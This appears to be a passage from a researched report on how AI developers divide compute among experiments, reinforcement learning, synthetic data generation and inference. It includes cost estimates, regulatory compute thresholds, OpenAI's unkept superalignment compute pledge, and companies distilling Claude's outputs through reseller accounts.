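
- The final run is a better guide to what the model can do. A thousand failed experiments may teach researchers something, but they don't make the model itself more capable.
- Regulators can learn about a large run in advance. Developers plan pre-training months ahead, but they may not know how much they will spend on experiments until they have finished them.
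- The boundary is clearer. One experiment can inform five later models, and a law that counted it would have to say which model it belongs to. Companies could lower a model's total by assigning experiments to other projects.
- A threshold on total development compute would favour followers. A company that copied a leader's methods could build an equally capable model with few experiments and stay below the limit.

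Compute thresholds work less well as developers get more of a model's abilities from inference. The technical report on inference scaling warns that this shift may be undermining the assumptions behind the thresholds. Internal use is another gap, because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

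When OpenAI restricted one class of model in August 2026, most of the compute moved to other models within a week. A rule that applies only to models above a threshold might likewise redirect research compute without reducing it much. Such a rule could be acceptable for controlling particular models, but it would be a poor way to slow AI development as a whole.

### What became of OpenAI's 20% pledge?

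In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The company promised the work 20% of its compute, Shapira reported at the time in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* puts the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%. The article is only a brief summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which Tech Brew describes as based on hundreds of pages of internal documents.

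The terms were vague from the start. One person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The amount also depends on whether the percentage applied to a fixed or a growing total of compute. If it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, a rough estimate is a fifth of the company's fleet at the end of that year, or about 21,000 H100-equivalents. That would have been 5% of the fleet a year later and about 1% at the end of 2025.

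## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has grown from almost nothing to a substantial part of training budgets, but its share depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In 2024, DeepSeek used less than 0.2% of its V3 model's training chip-hours for all post-training, including RL. A year later, its post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pre-training budget. In a 2026 run by Xiaomi, RL probably took less than 1% of the FLOP but around a tenth of the money. For OpenAI and xAI, the public evidence consists mostly of compute multiples and outside estimates.

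### One step of reinforcement learning

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, describes its run in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is a mixture of experts with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Each training step had four parts:

1. The system drew 1,568 tasks, about two thirds of them in coding and the rest in areas such as tool use, design and cybersecurity.
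2. The model attempted each task 16 times, which produced about 25,000 rollouts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.
3. Graders scored the rollouts. For most coding tasks, tests decided which rollouts passed, and a second model then compared the rollouts in a group and gave more credit to the better solutions.
4. An algorithm adjusted the parameters to make the better rollouts in each group more probable.

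At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token for generation and 6 for the update, a step takes

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx P \times G \times L \times N \times \left(\frac{2}{k} + 6\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of tasks that reach the update, $G$ the group size, $L$ the tokens per rollout, $N$ the active parameters and $k$ the share of rollouts that reach the update. With $L$ at 128,000, a step of Xiaomi's run covers 3.2 billion tokens. If every rollout reaches the update, generation takes 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and the update 8.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>, so generation is a quarter of the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

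Xiaomi discards groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, but the model has to generate them first. If only a third of rollouts were kept, the model would have to generate three times as many as the update uses, and generation would make up half of the arithmetic operations. Longer rollouts or larger groups raise the total number of operations without changing this share.

The formula leaves out grading and the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. Based on the layer sizes Xiaomi published, relating tokens could add about 60% to the compute for both generation and the update at this length.

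### Why the cost share exceeds the FLOP share

In Xiaomi's run, rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. If Xiaomi discarded few rollouts, generating them required about a third as much arithmetic as the updates, so each FLOP of generation cost about three times as much as a FLOP of updating.

This is partly because rollouts finish at different times. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives timings for two small models that learned to reason in Cantonese. In the more compute-intensive of their two RL stages, generation took 81% of a typical step for one model and 87% for the other. The second model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384. If all the rollouts start together and the update has to wait for the longest, a rollout of average length is active for only 23% of the generation time.

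Tools cause more waiting, because a coding agent that runs a test suite writes nothing until the tests finish. The chip can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but the paused rollout still occupies memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid processing the text again. These results take up more memory as the rollout gets longer, so a chip can hold fewer long rollouts than short ones. Each time the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, it can use them to write one token for every active rollout it holds. With fewer active rollouts, it does less arithmetic per fetch, which lowers utilisation.

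Running out of memory also caused some of the interruptions in Xiaomi's run. The scheduler used the lengths of finished rollouts to estimate how much memory new ones would need. Just after a start, only short rollouts had finished, so the scheduler admitted too many new ones and filled both the chips' memory and the reserve in the host servers.

To keep chips busy, Xiaomi interrupts unfinished rollouts when it has enough for an update and resumes them in the next step. This also takes extra compute, because the stored results were computed with the old parameters and the model has to reprocess all the text it has generated in the unfinished rollouts after each update.

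#### The same run in FLOP and in dollars

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its Pro model. The company's timeline of interruptions to the run covers 30 steps. If the run lasted only those steps, it took about 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 0.4% of the roughly 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to pre-train the model on 30 trillion tokens. A run twice as long would still have used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

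*MiMo-V2.6* gives a dollar figure for RL. Using the earlier cost formula, pre-training would cost about $18 million at 25% utilisation and $2.12 per H100-hour, which makes RL 13% of their combined cost. Uncertainty about prices and utilisation widens this to a range of roughly 8% to 20%.

The gap between 0.4% and 13% implies that RL ran at about 1% of the chips' peak speed, which is the bottom of the wider of Denain and Wu's two utilisation ranges for RL. Xiaomi may also have run more than 30 steps or paid more per chip-hour than this estimate assumes.

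*Thomson* (2026), a report on legal models from Thomson Reuters, allows a similar comparison for a small model that the company trained on top of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. RL, including the models that judged the answers, took 65% of the chip-hours in this further training but 48% of the FLOP. The FLOP figures assume 85% utilisation for continued pre-training, which is implausibly high as a share of peak arithmetic. The 85% may instead be the share of time the chips were busy, so the chip-hours are better evidence.

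### How the share has grown

DeepSeek's reports provide the longest record from one developer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, of which 5,000 went to post-training. At the report's assumed price of $2 an hour, post-training cost $10,000 out of a total of $5.6 million.

DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying much more RL to V3's base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this RL training at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training compute. That percentage compares chip-hours with the 2.664 million used to pre-train V3. The percentage in FLOP was probably lower, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

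*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. That budget includes supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't directly comparable with the R1-Zero figure.

Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. RL's share of training compute can't be calculated from these multiples alone, because a tenfold increase could take RL from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

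The available figures use several units and baselines:

| Model | Amount of RL | Compared with | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2%, all post-training | All training | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | V3's pre-training | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10%, all post-training | Pre-training | Described as cost |
| o3 and Grok 4 | About 10 times the predecessor's | Earlier model's RL | Second-hand multiple |
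| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13% | Pre-training plus RL | Dollars, pre-training estimated |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 65% | Training added to an existing model | Chip-hours |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | 84% | Training added to existing models | Chip-hours |
| Indic reasoning model | 1.4% | Training added to an existing model | Chip-hours |

In the last three cases, the teams started from a model that someone else had pre-trained. Their totals leave out pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, which makes RL's share larger. The teams also divided their compute differently. CantoneseLLM's developers used 1,697 chip-hours for their main RL stage and 327 for continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists only 763 chip-hours for RL out of about 53,000, though it counts only the run behind the released model, not tests or retries.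 These percentages don't indicate what share of its compute a frontier developer uses for RL.

Newer methods make it harder to say what counts as RL. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then replaced its usual final RL stage with distillation, in which one model writes its own rollouts and learns to match what the relevant specialist would have written. More than ten specialists acted as teachers. An analyst who counts only the final model's training would miss all the RL used to train its teachers. The distillation also uses compute much like RL does. If student and teacher have the same number of active parameters, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, checking it with the teacher takes another 2, and learning from it takes 6.

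### Why did GPT-5 use less training compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reinforcement learning and the other techniques behind reasoning models.

Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much pre-training compute as post-training compute. New techniques then made additional post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9%, although spending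 on it stays the same.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5, or continued post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives three reasons it probably did not. The techniques needed many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. They also needed high-quality post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. Finally, OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models had been better at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

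The explanation fits the timing, but it is an outsider's inference, and the tenfold saving is a rough figure that varies by benchmark. Lower running costs may also have made a smaller model attractive. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

### How performance grows with more reinforcement learning

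Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of this question, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems for testing, and measured how often the model solved them as training continued. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

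Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ chip-hours of RL, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the model approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of chip-hours at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison, their best recipe had a $B$ of about 2. With that value, the model has made 50% of its eventual gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. Each doubling past the midpoint therefore adds much less than the one before.

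The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Such forecasts can help developers compare methods, because some that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones.

The performance ceiling depended on the training setup. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, far more than the two-point margin of error. Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised the ceiling, though they slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

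The researchers also compared a method that generates a fixed batch of rollouts before each round of updates with one that generates rollouts continuously and switches to the new parameters mid-rollout. Both reached about the same performance ceiling, but the continuous method used less compute to get there because fewer chips stood idle.

#### Splitting a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning

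Each curve in that study describes one pre-trained model, so it cannot show whether a developer should have spent the compute on more pre-training instead. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where it was feasible to vary both stages. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their main comparison covered 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

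The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, it went from 5% of the FLOP to 32%. With little compute, the model was still too weak to benefit much from RL, and extra pre-training helped more. The researchers also fitted a formula to their results and used it to search for the best split at other budgets. The best share for RL was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

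Pre-training also made RL more productive. Models that predicted better after pre-training solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. The two stages complement each other, so a developer with a larger budget should usually increase both.

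RL mainly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. The chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries hardly changed for the larger models, and extra pre-training often raised it more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes found correct moves the model had almost never considered, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

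The largest chess budget was 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than a frontier training run. The trend toward RL is useful evidence, but the 28% figure is not a forecast for a model like GPT-6.

### Will reinforcement learning overtake pre-training?

RL can cost more than pre-training while using far fewer FLOP. If pre-training runs at 25% utilisation and RL at 10%, the midpoint of Denain and Wu's main range, the two cost the same when RL uses 40% as many FLOP as pre-training. If RL runs at about 3%, the midpoint of the range in their appendix, they cost the same when RL uses 13% as many.

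At the recent growth rate, reinforcement learning (RL) would soon use as many FLOP as pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase RL post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, RL would catch up in eight months. But that rate cannot last. Tripling RL takes little extra compute while it is a small part of the budget, but once RL makes up most of the budget, tripling it means nearly tripling all training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last little more than another year.

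A shortage of suitable tasks could stop it sooner. Xiaomi's 30 steps used about 47,000 groups of rollouts, each built around one task. For RL to cost as much as the estimated $18 million of pre-training, Xiaomi would have to run it about seven times as long, with 330,000 groups. To match pre-training's FLOP, it would need some 7,000 steps and 11 million groups. Tasks can be reused, but a model keeps learning from one only while it sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems that their model solved at least 90% of the time, because it no longer learned much from them.

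Each flattening curve describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so the curves don't show that returns to RL run out in general. New tasks or a larger model could raise the ceiling. Xiaomi's run produced large gains for its cost. The score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 for the Pro model and from 48.7 to 65.7 for the smaller Flash model, which received $0.9 million of RL.

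Still, most of Xiaomi's progress on that test came before RL began. The previous Pro model scored 19.0, and the new one reached 58.4 after pre-training, mid-training and a short round of fine-tuning. The mid-training data included examples of agents completing realistic tasks. If such examples can teach agents much of what they need to know, developers may not need to use as much compute for RL as for pre-training. However, the examples may come from models that went through a lot of RL.

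RL could plausibly cost a frontier developer as much as pre-training if the developer can find enough tasks. The evidence that RL already uses as many FLOP as pre-training is much weaker. RL's measured shares of full training budgets are far below that level, and the higher shares come from teams that skipped pre-training.

#### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI would have more chips and could no longer rely on increases in post-training that took little compute. It warned that shortages of pre-training data or RL environments could prevent this.

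The forecast was probably right in terms of chip capacity. Greg Brockman has said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. The midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5 is 63,000 H100s for 122 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would provide the same capacity in 77 days, and 100,000 GB200s would provide it in 30. The same number of GB200s would match even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, 100,000 H100s for 165 days, in 65 days.

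Astra's FLOP count is less certain, because Brockman gave neither the length of the run nor the split between pre-training and RL. Rollouts at 3% utilisation take about eight times as long as pre-training at 25% to perform the same number of operations. If Astra's chips spent most of their time on rollouts at that utilisation, Astra could have used more chip-hours than GPT-4.5 but fewer FLOP.

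## How much compute goes into generating synthetic data?

Open projects that publish their chip-hours have used between about a fifth and two thirds of those hours to generate synthetic data. No frontier developer has published a figure. Generating a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost roughly $1 million to $300 million, depending mostly on the size of the model used and how much of its output the developer discards. The high end of that range is about 3% of what Microsoft charged OpenAI under research and development in 2025.

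Synthetic data here means model-generated text that a developer stores and trains on later. It excludes rollouts used for a single reinforcement learning update.

### What developers generate

The largest volumes of synthetic data are rewritten web text. A model rewrites a web page as a clearer article, a table or a set of questions and answers. A small model can do this because the facts are already on the page. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text.

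A model can also write textbooks and exercises from a topic or a short source passage. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which had 1.3 billion parameters, was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. *It's All Training* (2026), a report on a synthetic corpus called SYNTH, says that Phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models, but that Microsoft brought back selected web text for later Phi models. The report also warns that using a single textbook template tends to produce repetitive data.

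*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes how its developers produced 259 million programming tasks. To avoid repetition, they gave the generator a random combination of a programming concept, a snippet of real code, a difficulty level and other settings. Even tasks built on the same concept shared only 1% of their five-token sequences.

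In distillation, a stronger teacher model answers questions and a student model learns to predict its answers. The answers often include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Some developers keep only traces that pass a check. For one dataset, the K2-Horizon team asked for texts with requirements such as a word limit, and kept only responses that met all of them. The team did not check most of its data, arguing that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, which a strict filter would discard.

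Recorded agent sessions, which include a model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, can be very long. Figures in *TrajLong* (2026) imply that sessions in one of Nvidia's software-engineering datasets average about 60,000 tokens, compared with 5,400 for Nvidia's simpler tool-calling conversations. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that Alibaba discards sessions that fail the task, contain malformed tool calls or lack a proper ending. It also found that training on sessions from one agent framework helps little in another. A developer may therefore have to record similar work several times.

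### The cost of generating and of training

The earlier rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter to write a token and 6 to train on it applies here too, except that the developer also pays for the tokens it discards. Hence

$$C_{\text{generation}} \approx \frac{2 N_g D}{k}, \qquad C_{\text{training}} \approx 6 N_s D E$$

where $N_g$ and $N_s$ are the active parameters of the generator and the student, $D$ is the number of tokens kept, $k$ is the share of written tokens kept, and $E$ is the number of passes the student makes over the data. Dividing one by the other gives

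$$\frac{C_{\text{generation}}}{C_{\text{training}}} \approx \frac{N_g}{3kEN_s}$$

If a developer keeps all the synthetic data and trains on it once, generating the data takes more arithmetic than training on it only when the generator has over three times as many active parameters as the model being trained.

Suppose a generator with 3 billion active parameters rewrites web pages into 5 trillion tokens, half of the training data for the example model with 100 billion active parameters. Generation takes 2 × 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Training the larger model on those tokens takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 100 times as much.

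If a teacher as large as the student generates 1 trillion tokens of reasoning and the developer keeps a tenth, generation takes 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and one pass of training takes 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Generation therefore takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. With the same teacher and a student of 10 billion active parameters, it would take 33 times as much. Because the data is so valuable, the developer might train the student on it several times. With four passes, training the larger student would again take slightly more compute than generation.

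Generating data takes a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP because it uses chips less efficiently than training does. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares the chip-hours used to generate several open datasets. For the two datasets generated by a known dense model, the token counts imply utilisation of about 3% and 4.5%. If utilisation is 4% for generation and 25% for pre-training, a FLOP of generation takes about six times as many chip-hours as a FLOP of training. In the web-text example, generation would then take 6% as many chip-hours as training on the result.

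With the same 4% and $2.12 per chip-hour, the kinds of data differ greatly in price. The generator sizes and shares kept below are illustrative:

| Kind | Generator's active parameters | Share of tokens kept | Cost per billion tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web text | 3 billion | All | $90 |
| Textbooks and questions | 12 billion | All | $360 |
| Teacher's answers, unchecked | 32 billion | 75% | $1,300 |
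| Recorded agent sessions | 100 billion | 30% | $10,000, plus the software environments |
| Filtered reasoning traces | 100 billion | 10% | $30,000 |

#### Filtering can cost more than writing

The rule leaves out the compute used to read source documents and judge the output. Judging can cost more than generating the data. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), generating examples of helpful answers with an 8-billion-parameter model cost $16, but judging them with a 32-billion-parameter model cost $1,053. For summaries, the costs were $13 and $2,112. The judge was four times as large as the generator, and because it reasoned at length about each pair of answers, it produced about 55 times as many tokens for the helpful answers.

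The share of samples kept should also be measured in tokens, since rejected samples are often the longest. When the K2-Horizon team generated solutions to its programming tasks, 11% of attempts hit the 32,000-token limit, while the median attempt used 8,600 tokens. The attempts that hit the limit probably used roughly a quarter of all the tokens generated. In mathematics, much of the waste came from problems that involved factoring large numbers or testing whether they were prime. These made up 4% of the problems but 59% of one generator's over-limit attempts and 70% of the other's.

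### What open projects have disclosed

Few reports give the chip-hours used for generation. The following figures come mostly from the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, whose own dataset is FinePhrase:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | Generation, H100-hours | Tokens per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Several fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million |
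| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 33 million |

The table uses the developers' own figure for SYNTH because the comparison's figure of 4,000 hours appears too low. At $2.12 an hour, REWIRE cost about $750,000 and FinePhrase $31,000, although FinePhrase has more tokens.

Cosmopedia is the best available guide to how much compute it took to generate Phi's early synthetic textbooks, because it was an open attempt to reproduce their recipe. Training a model the size of Phi-1.5 for one pass over Cosmopedia's 25 billion tokens would take about 220 chip-hours at 25% utilisation. Generating those tokens took at least 45 times as many chip-hours.

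SYNTH's developers published a full account of their compute use. They used 16,044 chip-hours, including 10,804 for generation and 4,936 for training. Much of the generation was exploratory. They also bought 133 million tokens from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to train their generators. Producing the final corpus took about seven times as many chip-hours as training a 600-million-parameter model on it. If the corpus's chip-hours are divided equally among the four models trained on it, that model's share is 1,536, or 1.8 times the chip-hours used to train it.

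#### Nvidia's Nemotron datasets

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the sizes of the generating models and their token counts, but no chip-hours for generation. Nvidia used a Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters to rewrite web pages into 2.1 trillion tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Nemotron 3 Nano has 3.2 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The rewriting therefore used about 2.6% as much compute as the pre-training.

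Synthetic code took about twice as much compute to generate as the rewritten web text, though it had less than a fifth as many tokens. Nvidia generated it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists four parts of the dataset totalling 389 billion tokens. Nvidia publishes the data, so the German and English project could train on all four parts twice without generating them itself.

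For graduate-level science questions, Nvidia used a teacher model with 22 billion active parameters. It kept the examples generated from only about half of the source documents, which left 31.7 billion tokens. Generation therefore took at least 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, 4.6 times as much as training Nemotron 3 Nano once on those tokens.

Together, the synthetic web text, code and science questions took about 8% as many FLOP to generate as the model took to pre-train. At 4% utilisation for generation and 25% for pre-training, generation would take about half as many chip-hours as pre-training. Nvidia can reuse the data for larger models, which lowers the generation compute per model.

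#### Trillions of synthetic tokens

K2-Horizon's developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Qwen3-32B generated 800 billion of them. If GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 5 billion active parameters, generated all the rest, generation took around 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is 7% of the FLOP used to pre-train the largest model, or 1.7% of the total for all six models in the family. On the same utilisation assumptions, generation would have taken 11% as many chip-hours as pre-training all six.

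The compute needed to generate Trinity Large's synthetic data depends on the generator model, which Sirovatka and colleagues do not name. Pre-training Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 million H100-hours. Generating 8 trillion synthetic tokens would take 0.24 million H100-hours at FinePhrase's speed but 7 million at REWIRE's. The actual figure is probably closer to the lower estimate, because DatologyAI's earlier research found little benefit from using a rewriting model larger than about 3 billion parameters.

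Reports from the best-known Chinese developers give less detail. Moonshot uses rewritten text to train its Kimi models, but *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the reports on Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 neither release their synthetic data for training agents nor explain in detail how the companies made it. DeepSeek's models have also generated training data for other developers' models. Nvidia used answers from DeepSeek-R1 in Nemotron 3 Nano's training data, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes long translations written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The company building the new model pays to run the DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek has already paid to train.

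Generating tasks for agents can take much less compute than using them. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 3,500 chip-hours for making tasks and environments, plus $2,800 for commercial models, compared with 61,000 chip-hours for experiments.

### Is the compute better spent on more training?

Niklaus and colleagues tested how large a generator needs to be. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half web text and half rewritten text, and varied which generator did the rewriting. Models trained on data from a 1-billion-parameter generator averaged 15.3 on benchmarks, compared with 14.8 for a 27-billion-parameter generator. When the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters, a 12-billion-parameter generator scored 0.2 points higher than the 1-billion-parameter one, too little to distinguish from random variation between runs.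 A larger generator did help with one complicated prompt that asked for planning before rewriting.

One Qwen model followed the instructions more reliably than SmolLM2, but student models learned less from its outputs, about three quarters of which began with the same word.

Small models can also be the better choice for generating some reasoning data. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared mathematics solutions generated by Google's 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. With equal compute, the smaller model could write about three solutions for every one from the larger. Models trained on the smaller model's solutions did better, even when the model being trained was the 27-billion-parameter one. This probably works best where software can check the final answer. For tasks that the small model almost never solves, extra attempts would help little.

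Testing whether to generate data at all is harder. A student model trained on FinePhrase's best format scored 17.2, against 13.8 for one trained on a strong web dataset, but both trained on the same number of tokens. Even the rewriting run that used the least compute in the study took 8 chip-days, slightly more than the roughly 7 that training the student would take at 25% utilisation. A comparison at equal total compute would therefore have given the web-only student about twice as much training.

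SYNTH's developers found an even larger advantage. Their model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models trained on other text. However, it used about 2.5 times as many chip-hours as either of them, including data generation. One of the two was also a weak baseline because its training repeated a small Wikipedia corpus about 17 times.

Synthetic data is easier to justify when a developer is running out of good text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compared generating new versions of a limited dataset with simply repeating it. Generation, including training the generator, took 26.7% of all chip-hours for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. In both cases, the synthetic data produced better models than repetition did. These results suggest that generation takes a smaller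 share of compute as the student grows, since a larger student needs more compute to learn from each token.

These students are far smaller than frontier models, and the best data for a small model may be wrong for a large one. When the K2-Horizon team compared three data mixtures, the one that worked best at 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and question-and-answer data helped small models quickly, while web text became more useful as models grew. The experiments are good evidence for using small generators to rewrite text, but they don't show how much of its compute a frontier developer should spend on generation.

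### Why nobody knows the frontier total

Developers record the cost of generating data under research and development, together with experiments, evaluation and training, so the available figures set only very loose upper limits on it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs, and that MiniMax spent about $109 million over four quarters. Synthetic data cannot have cost more than that, but much of the money must have gone to experiments and unreleased models.

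The two OpenAI leaks for 2025 could be consistent if the company spent $5.7 billion on research inference. That amount would be another upper limit on its spending on synthetic data, but it would also cover rollouts, evaluations and internal agents.

The cost rule gives a more useful estimate, though it depends on guesses about the data. Suppose a frontier developer wants 10 trillion synthetic tokens:

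- A generator with 3 billion active parameters and no filtering would cost about $0.9 million.
- A generator with 100 billion active parameters and no filtering would cost about $30 million.
- The larger generator, with only one token in ten kept, would cost about $300 million.

Trial versions of a dataset add to its cost. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in the experiments behind their 486-billion-token dataset. Doubling the highest estimate to allow for such work gives $600 million, about 6% of what Microsoft charged OpenAI for R&D in 2025. A developer could spend more if it used a much larger teacher, judged every sample at length or generated several such corpora a year. But rewritten text alone would almost certainly account for a small part of a frontier developer's research budget.

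### Buying a rival's answers

A company can also get training data by paying to use a competitor's model, which generates the data on the competitor's chips. The buyer records the cost as purchased inference, which may not appear under R&D compute. The seller records the same computing as deployment inference because it treats the buyer like any other customer.

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are the largest case with a published count. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the Chinese developers it identified got access through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also attributes 3.4 million exchanges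 to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to support export controls, so it has an interest in presenting the campaigns as important, but it also has account records that outsiders lack.

Anthropic gives no token counts or prices. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 5,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $15 per million, they would have cost $390,000, or 0.3% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute over four quarters. Exchanges ten times as long would have cost $3.9 million, or 3%. The resellers' prices could have been higher or lower.

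At $15 per million, a billion output tokens cost $15,000, about five times the estimated computing cost of generating them with a teacher model that has 100 billion active parameters. Buying them could still be cheaper for a company that has no model as good as Claude, because developing one would cost far more. Some of the purchases may also have replaced other research compute. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which DeepSeek would otherwise have done on its own chips during reinforcement learning.

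## What decides the split between training and inference?

A developer can get better answers from a model by training it more or by using more compute for each answer. Under simple assumptions, the total cost is lowest when the developer spends similar amounts on training and inference. That result applies to a single model and probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have spent comparable amounts on all their research and on serving users. Competition, demand, contracts and investors' money probably matter more.

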